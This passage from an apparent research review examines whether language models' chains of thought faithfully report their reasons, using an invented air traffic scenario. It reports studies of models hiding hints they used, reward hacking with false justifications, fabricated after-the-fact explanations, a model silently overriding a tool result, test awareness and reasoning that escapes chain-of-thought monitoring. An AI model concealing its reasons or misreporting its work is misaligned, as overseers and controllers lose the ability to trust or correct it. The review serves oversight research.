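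Chang and colleagues also tested Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek's chat model, names that the two companies reuse for successive versions.

The newest models these researchers tested as controllers or safety monitors date from early 2026, and the Delft results come from models two years older. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the error rates are poor estimates of how a system built in December 2026 would perform. A stronger model might well notice that FLIGHT2 and FLIGHT4 were heading for the same altitude. But a higher score for resolving conflicts would not show whether the model's explanation reported what had actually produced its plan.

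## Controlled experiments on whether models state their real reasons

None of the simulator studies measured whether a model's explanation reported what had produced its decision. Researchers have measured this mainly on multiple-choice questions, where they control everything in the prompt. They can't look up the model's true reasons, so they change the question or the stated reasoning and see whether the answer and the explanation change too.

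### The hint test

A hint test plants a clue in a question and checks whether a model that used the clue says so. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The researcher asks the model a question without a hint and records its answer and its chain of thought.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts the hint as used.
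4. For those cases only, a judge (normally another language model) reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is then

faithfulness = cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ cases that used the hint

Cases in which the model ignored the hint don't count, because the model had no influence to disclose.

The third step can go wrong. A model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, so it may land on the hinted answer by chance. It then has no reason to mention the hint, but the test counts its silence as unfaithful, which makes the score too low. Switches to answers that nobody hinted at give an idea of how often this happens. Suppose each question has n options, and that a of the s switches to the hinted option come with an acknowledgement. If the model also makes u switches to the remaining n − 2 options, a corrected score is

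a ÷ (s − u ÷ (n − 2))

For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option 300 times and to one of the two remaining options 60 times. Random switching seems to account for about 30 switches to each option, so the hint probably caused only 270 of the 300. If 90 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the score is 30% (90/300) before the correction and 33% (90/270) after it.

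This correction assumes that switches made by chance are spread evenly across the options. If the hinted option was already the model's second choice, the correction will be too small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that Anthropic's own correction deals with guessing in every case. METR avoided the problem by asking maths questions with whole-number answers that a model could hardly guess.

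Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was a pattern in the position of the right answers in the prompt's examples. The pattern shifted the models' answers but was never mentioned in their chains of thought. This closely resembles the invented Heron 21 fault, in which the model copies a pattern in its examples and sends down the first aircraft on the list.

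### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning

In an intervention test, the researcher keeps the question the same and changes the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues developed several versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using Anthropic's models.

| What the researcher does | Telling result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | Same answer | The model didn't need the missing steps |
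| Inserts a mistake | Same answer | The model wasn't relying on that step, or noticed the mistake |
| Paraphrases the reasoning | Different answer | The exact wording carried something that its meaning did not |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | Same answer | The content of the reasoning made no difference |

The first test can detect when a model has settled on its answer early. If an agent gives Heron 21 the same descent after one sentence of reasoning as after ten, the last nine sentences probably didn't affect the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Boppana and colleagues found a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer.

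Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks and also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* summarises their finding that, among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable values), one with 13 billion scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger models.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that this result may arise because more questions are easy for a larger model, which can answer them without any written steps. It need not mean that larger models are less honest. The LessWrong essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* uses an imagined machine that takes over a person's voice to illustrate the problem. The machine makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. Someone who says "French"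 is telling the truth, but an experimenter who inserted the mistake would count the answer as unfaithful.

The essay is right that this kind of result isn't evidence of deceit. In air traffic control, a model that overrides a corrupted distance because it has already read the radar data is doing what a controller would want. The essay also points out that a chain of thought can be accurate without affecting the answer, if both report a conclusion the model had already reached. But an engineer who finds that the answer doesn't depend on the text needs another reason to believe the text.

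### The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. There were six types of hint:

- the opinion of a Stanford professor;
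- an answer that the model had supposedly given before;
- a visual pattern that marked the answer;
- metadata that contained the answer;
- a piece of grading code that revealed the expected answer;
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

On average across the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it used and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39%. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude acknowledged 41% of the more worrying hints, such as the unauthorised access, and R1 acknowledged 19%.

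The unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Both models also tended to be less faithful on harder questions. This is a problem for air traffic control, because a controller would most need an honest explanation when the conflict is complicated.

Chen and colleagues hoped that training a model on problems that require long reasoning would make it rely more on its chain of thought and so disclose more in it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding it for correct results. Its scores for disclosing its real reasons at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to their starting values, but levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%.

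In the last experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases. In over half of the test environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

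Developers of an air traffic agent could easily create the same conditions by accident. The Delft system marked a command "Do" if it removed at least one conflict, even if it created another. If developers used that label as a training reward, a model might learn to swap one conflict for another. Chen's result suggests that its chain of thought would describe the swap as an ordinary solution.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situations were contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, and the study tested models from only two companies. The most important limit it acknowledges is that the questions may have been too easy to require a chain of thought, so the results might not apply to tasks that require one.

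These tests also differ from the faults that worry engineers because the hints usually point to wrong answers, whereas a shortcut that survives a developer's testing will usually give right ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, a model may be least likely to disclose a shortcut while the shortcut still gives right answers.

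### Tests of newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect.

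DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Chen's study. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and the judge was probably more generous. A score that can change this much between studies isn't a stable property of the model, so a safety case shouldn't treat it as a measured failure rate.

Young scored the same chains of thought with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The overall score rose to 82.6%, and the results for individual hint types changed much more.

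| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. But by the phrase search, they acknowledge the professor more often than any other hint. This is probably because the search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An engineer needs to know whether it did, so Claude's stricter judgement is more useful, if it is accurate. Young also writes that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods, but the models' published scores don't fit this. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by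 one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Since OpenAI and Anthropic give customers at most a summary of the raw chain of thought for their commercial models, a controller could easily receive only text that omits the real reason.

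Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that they acknowledged hints in only 20.7% of all trials. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. In Mehta's full results, models followed the hint in 1,281 trials and acknowledged it in 899 of those, or 70%. The 70% figure is still too favourable, because it includes trials in which the prompt told the model to look for hints and report them.

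Mehta also tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell models to disclose what influenced them. In the main experiment, this instruction raised acknowledgement of hints to 100%, but models given it also reported a hint in 68% of trials where the question contained none. In a further experiment, the instruction was associated with a fall in accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models followed misleading hints more often. The questions weren't matched across conditions, so differences between them may explain part of the fall. Merely telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference.

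Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. Nearly all the models answered that they had noticed one, which Mehta takes as evidence that they deliberately left it out of their stated reasoning. A leading question could produce the same answer. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. Mehta classifies 317 cases as silently following the hint and then denying it, but the model confirmed noticing the hint in all but about 33 trials in the relevant conditions. Perhaps in the other cases the model acknowledged seeing the hint but denied that it had any effect. An investigator who questioned such a model after an accident would get a false answer.

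The test closest to an air traffic agent's situation concerns information that arrives through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

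Gema and colleagues then measured how often, when an answer sided with the user, the chain of thought recorded the decision to do so. In all 15 models, this was less common when the evidence came through a tool rather than in the user's message, and also when the model had to infer the user's views. The gap between the two sources of evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Prompting models to attribute their information narrowed this gap in only seven of them, sometimes by reducing disclosure when the evidence was in the user's message.

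The scores are probably too low. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's side only about half the time, so some matches may be coincidences that the model had no reason to explain. But coincidence doesn't easily account for the difference between tools and messages, because the evidence was worded the same in both. The Delft agent gets all its traffic data through tools, and that data doesn't explicitly identify the first aircraft on the list as the one to move. However, a user's political opinions are a very different kind of influence from the order of a list, and nobody has shown that models treat the two alike.

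Gema and colleagues also found signs of test awareness in some models, which makes test results weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The rate of these signs was highest for Kimi K2.6, at 14.1%, and stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Both arguments can't be right, and if a model does this consistently, something other than the arguments is probably determining its answers.

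This method doesn't require the researcher to guess the real cause in advance, though it doesn't identify that cause. An engineer could apply it to Heron 21 and Plover 6 by asking the model in one run whether Heron 21 is the better aircraft to move, and in another whether Plover 6 is. If the model confidently answered yes both times, with sensible remarks about distance and level, that would show that the remarks hadn't determined its answers.

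### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

The main objection to the hint test is that it treats an omission as a falsehood. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reran the test on three small models with three types of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on those chains of thought.

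The first test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The second test trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. By this standard, at least half of the failures that the test could assess were faithful for Llama 3.2 3B, and results were similar for Llama 3 8B in most settings.

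These results show that the text is often related to the answer even when it omits the hint. But the two tests measure whether the text influences the answer, and the hint test measures whether the text discloses the hint, so a chain of thought can pass both of the first tests and fail the hint test. The forgetting test is also lenient, because one relevant step is enough to pass.

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, c the original chain of thought and c′ the one written after seeing the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages of

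direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Reasoning written after the professor hint pushed all three small models toward the hinted answer on every set of questions, even though it never mentioned the professor. The chain of thought therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying a decision that the model had already made.

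This is only partly reassuring for an engineer. If the order of the list leads the model to argue for moving Heron 21, and that written argument leads it to issue the descent, the argument is a real cause of the instruction. But the reader still doesn't learn why the model argued for that move.

The researchers also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and, using those that led to the hinted answer, estimated the probability that at least one in k would mention the hint. With n usable samples, of which c mention it, this is

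1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for the other types of hint, extra samples made little difference to any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava think the rise shows that the model is summarising and sometimes leaves the hint out. They argue that it doesn't fit a model that is faithful only at random. But the formula rises with k whenever any sample mentions the hint. If each chain of thought independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the formula would reach about 90% with 16 samples. The differences between hint types are better evidence for their view. Either way, a controller reads one explanation and cannot tell whether it is the one in eight that contains the real reason.

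The researchers acknowledge that their method for detecting mentions of the hint was weak. The model that judged each chain of thought agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The conclusions held when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words.

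### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for long calculations. If a model can't work something out without writing, the steps have to appear in the text in some form. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without working anything out, so METR sees no particular reason to expect the hint in the text.

To test this, METR's researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried. A right answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters and add. For each clue, the researchers measured how often the model could find the answer without writing out its reasoning. The model could use the three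 simple hints they took from Anthropic's tests without doing so.

METR then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. The chain of thought plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and those may have been labelling errors. This result is far better than Chen's, but METR also used a more lenient standard. A chain of thought passed if it showed the counting and the addition, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. The models were unreliable by the stricter standard of saying that they had used a clue, even when the clue was difficult. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

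METR also found that OpenAI's o3 could detect when the model had used a clue, which may matter more in practice. o3 saw the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the chain of thought often didn't mention.

A detector like this would still raise mostly false alarms if shortcuts were rare. If an agent took a shortcut in 1% of 10,000 decisions, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 shortcuts and wrongly flag about 376 sound decisions. The task also probably made detection easier, because the model couldn't solve the problems in the clue runs and so its text couldn't contain a genuine solution. An agent that moves Heron 21 because of its place on the list can easily write a valid argument about the two-mile gap, and a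 detector would find nothing missing.

### Which kind of task resolving a conflict is

A model doesn't need written reasoning to resolve a simple conflict between aircraft. Once conventional software has reported that two aircraft will pass too close, the model only has to choose a turn or a new altitude. Xue and colleagues' GPT-2 agent usually succeeded at a similar task while writing only a number. The hint tests are therefore the better guide for conflicts like these.

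Resolving a conflict among four aircraft is more like METR's difficult clues, at least for the models in the Delft study, because there are six pairs to compare and each change of level can create a new conflict. If a model has to work through the pairs in writing, the text is likely to show which ones it considered. The Delft planner produced a bad plan, but an engineer could still learn something from its text, which covered five pairs and left out the sixth.

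But METR's argument applies to an unwanted influence only if the model needs written reasoning to act on it. A model can follow a rule such as "move the first aircraft on the list" without written reasoning, however complicated the traffic is. It could choose the aircraft that way and then use the chain of thought to calculate a safe level for it. The chain of thought would show the calculation faithfully without explaining why the model chose that aircraft. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a mistake in a long calculation than a simple bias at the start of one.

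An engineer can measure how much an agent needs its chain of thought by running the same conflicts with and without it. If the agent resolves nearly all of them without writing, there is little reason to expect its written reasoning to contain the steps that mattered. The engineer would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, because models are quickly getting better at reasoning without text. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that take about 6 minutes.

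Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already noticed less visible reasoning in Astra in September. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without written steps improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. A model that can do 40 minutes of competition maths without writing may also be able to resolve a four-aircraft conflict without writing.

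## Evidence from inside the model

Hint tests rely on a model's behaviour alone. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine the calculations that lead from a prompt to an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, this is the only way to catch some shortcuts, because the written reasoning can be coherent even when it omits them.

### Tracing an answer to its causes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how these numbers produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method has four steps:

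1. They train a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme.
2. For one prompt and one output token, they calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. The resulting network of influences is an attribution graph.
3. They discard the weak influences, then group and label the remaining features by hand.
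4. They return to the real model, suppress or replace a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model. In one example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed the intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

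### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 and traced its answer, 95, to two parallel calculations. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

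The memorised fact also turned up in tasks that don't look like addition, such as predicting the year of a journal volume in a citation. When the researchers replaced it in the citation task with the fact for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the fact to work out the year.

They then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method, which is taught in schools, gives the right answer, but the graph contains no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learns to add through a separate process that adjusts its internal calculations until the answers come out right, and nothing in training makes its explanations match those calculations.

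On the available evidence, the model's explanation that it carried the 1 is wrong, though the graph may have missed something. Barez and colleagues are too generous in treating the case as an incomplete chain of thought, "lossy, not false". The model produced the explanation only after the answer, and carrying the 1 isn't a shortened description of what the graph shows. The explanation resembles the answers of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave the reasons people usually give for such a choice.

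After-the-fact explanations can also be accurate. In another case, Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead asked about reduced appetite, a symptom of another illness it had represented. The diagnosis it named afterwards was therefore a cause of its choice.

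Another medical case was inconclusive. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude chose to ask about chest pain and explained that it could indicate something immediately life-threatening. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether that danger had influenced the choice. A doctor or a controller would want to confirm this kind of reason.

### Working backwards from a hint

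The other well-known case concerns reasoning written before the answer. Claude had to calculate 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do without a calculator. The user mentioned that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude then wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, which gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

The graph shows the opposite order. The 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that was still to come, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, or those for dividing by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought arrived at the new one. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755, so the invented figure would survive a casual check.)

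Some tests that edit a chain of thought could miss this. If an experimenter changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably multiply by 5 and answer 3. The experimenter might conclude that the model relied on its stated calculation. It would have relied on the multiplication, but the text would still misrepresent where the 0.8 came from.

Two comparisons help show when this happens. Without a hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude could work out, it took the root of 64 and got the right answer whatever the user suggested. So Claude reasoned honestly when it could solve the problem, but fitted its reasoning to the hint when it could not. These results come from only a few prompts, but they match Chen and colleagues' finding that models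 tended to disclose less on harder questions.

The same thing could happen whenever a controller asks an air traffic agent to confirm an estimate. If the controller writes "I make it six miles between Heron 21 and Plover 6" and the agent can't calculate the distance reliably, it may write a calculation that comes to six. The controller would mistake this for an independent check. Separate software that calculates the distance without receiving the controller's estimate would avoid the problem.

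### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published cases from that quarter. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. A prompt for an air traffic agent, which includes instructions, an aircraft list and tool results, can run to thousands of words.

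Each graph also explains only one token. The instruction "Heron 21, descend to flight level 340" contains at least three decisions (which aircraft to move, which way and how far), so an engineer would need a graph for each.

A more basic gap is that the method takes the model's attention as given instead of explaining it. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. In the cosine case, the researchers could show that Claude used the hint but not why it attended to the hint. The same gap may well apply to the list-order fault in the Heron 21 case. A graph could show that the model took the name "Heron 21" from the aircraft list without showing that it did so because the name came first.

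The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem. They acknowledge that this made their task easier than an audit where nobody knows what is wrong.

Access to the model is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The software needs a model's internal values, so an air navigation provider that rents a closed model can't use it and would have to rely on the developer to investigate.

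### Translating activations into text

A newer approach skips the graph and translates an activation directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check the description directly and use the quality of the rebuilt activation instead. The score is

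variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores don't measure how many of the translators' statements are true. The translators made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, one translator, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

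Those checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. To test whether a description captures a cause of the model's behaviour, the researchers edit it, turn both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activation. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a particular couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

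In the case most relevant to an air traffic agent, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool and report the result. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed those for the tool's 92.

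The model's sum was right and the tool's was wrong, so the answer did no harm. But the user had asked for the tool's result and did not get it. The Delft agent gets all its distances from tools. If a similar agent replaced a measured distance with its own estimate, its explanation could cite a figure that no instrument had produced. An engineer could catch that substitution by comparing the explanation with the tool log, without looking inside the model.

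Translation can also miss things, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used translation to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They translated 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the results. The method detected awareness in several tests where the model had written nothing about it. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the method detected awareness less often than the model's text expressed it. The random tokens mostly missed the relevant passage, and even the tokens next to that passage gave no sign of it.

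Related methods have different weaknesses. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering translators in a similar way and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by up to 10% either way. The translators also confidently made up answers, sometimes based on hints in the question. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It needs only one simple mathematical operation per layer, so it should take much less compute to run, but they present the results as preliminary.

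### The position in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, has since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and is finding it more tractable to translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on this kind of translation, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

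One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve, it therefore becomes more necessary to inspect their internals, whether or not the methods for doing so are ready.

### Certifying one explanation in time

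Heron 21 is ten minutes from the crossing point, so its controller can't use an attribution graph that takes hours to interpret. Translations of the model's activations might be ready in time, but they would take too long to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translator writes about 500 tokens for each activation. If the instruction and its explanation come to 60 tokens, translating one activation per token would produce about 30,000 tokens. With enough hardware, a computer translating the activations in parallel might finish in seconds, but a person would need well over an hour to read the result.

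Another language model could read the translations. The grader that checked them for test awareness agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 translations, so a machine can apparently answer a narrow question about such texts quite well, though its answer can't be more reliable than the translations.

Even an accurate translation might not show whether the explanation is faithful. The model was given the positions of both aircraft, so its activations probably represent the conflict with Plover 6 whether it chose Heron 21 for a good reason or because of its place on the list. The translation would mention the conflict either way. To tell which reason mattered, the system would have to change the activation and see whether the instruction changed. If such edits worked only half the time, as they did with the couplet, this test would reject about half of the faithful explanations. Rerunning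 the agent with the list reversed would be quicker and more direct, but someone would have to suspect the list before they thought to try it.

The translator is also a language model, and it starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could make inferences and describe things the activation doesn't contain. A controller who treated its output as certifying the model's stated reasoning would be relying on text that could also be plausible but wrong.

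Engineers have more time before a system enters service, and can use translation to find faults they hadn't thought to test for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The translations showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they confirmed the fault when they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

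Investigators also have time to use interpretability, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has been using it to investigate recent incidents. For an air traffic agent, the log of inputs and outputs that EASA wants would let investigators recompute the activations if it contains the exact text the model received and someone has kept the same version of the model. If the model is rented, only the developer could do this, so the air traffic provider would need the developer to agree, before any accident, to keep old versions.

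## Experiments with controllers and others who receive explanations

An explanation affects the person who reads it whether or not it is faithful. If a controller has to approve each instruction, a useful explanation would lead them to accept more of the right instructions and fewer of the wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a system's wrong output overreliance. An experiment that counts only how often people agree with a system can't detect overreliance, because the count doesn't separate agreement with correct outputs from agreement with incorrect ones.

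Three European projects, ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS, have tested explanations on air traffic controllers. None used a language model. Their explanations were mostly visual (coloured maps, diagrams and tables), with a little text in MAHALO. These projects still provide the best evidence on how controllers respond to an explanation when they have a conflict to resolve.

### Controllers who preferred the bare solution

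Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe the ARTIMATION trial in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. It had 21 participants. According to the methods section, 11 were experts (instructors and former controllers) and 10 were students about to start work at a control centre, though the abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students. A genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths and keeps varying the better ones, proposed a solution to each conflict. Participants saw it in one of three forms:

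- The "black box" showed only the solution, with the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the other paths that the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest solution that would still work if the controller waited.

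For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then saw the display for up to 60 seconds, but could move on after 30. Afterward, they drew the solution they wanted.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. The heat map and storyboard don't seem to have made people feel they understood the algorithm better. In the hard scenarios, all three displays got the same average score, 3.44 out of 5, for understanding why the algorithm had proposed its solution.

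Participants also saw risks in the explanations. The heat map could hide important information on the radar screen, and the storyboard could hold a controller's attention for too long. Some, mostly students, said that a proposal unlike their own made them doubt their own solution.

The black box had an advantage because it resembled tools the experts already used and because they had little training on the other two. The trial also measured mainly opinions. The researchers didn't deliberately include wrong solutions, so the results don't show whether a heat map would have helped anyone catch one.

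### Explanations that made disagreement easier

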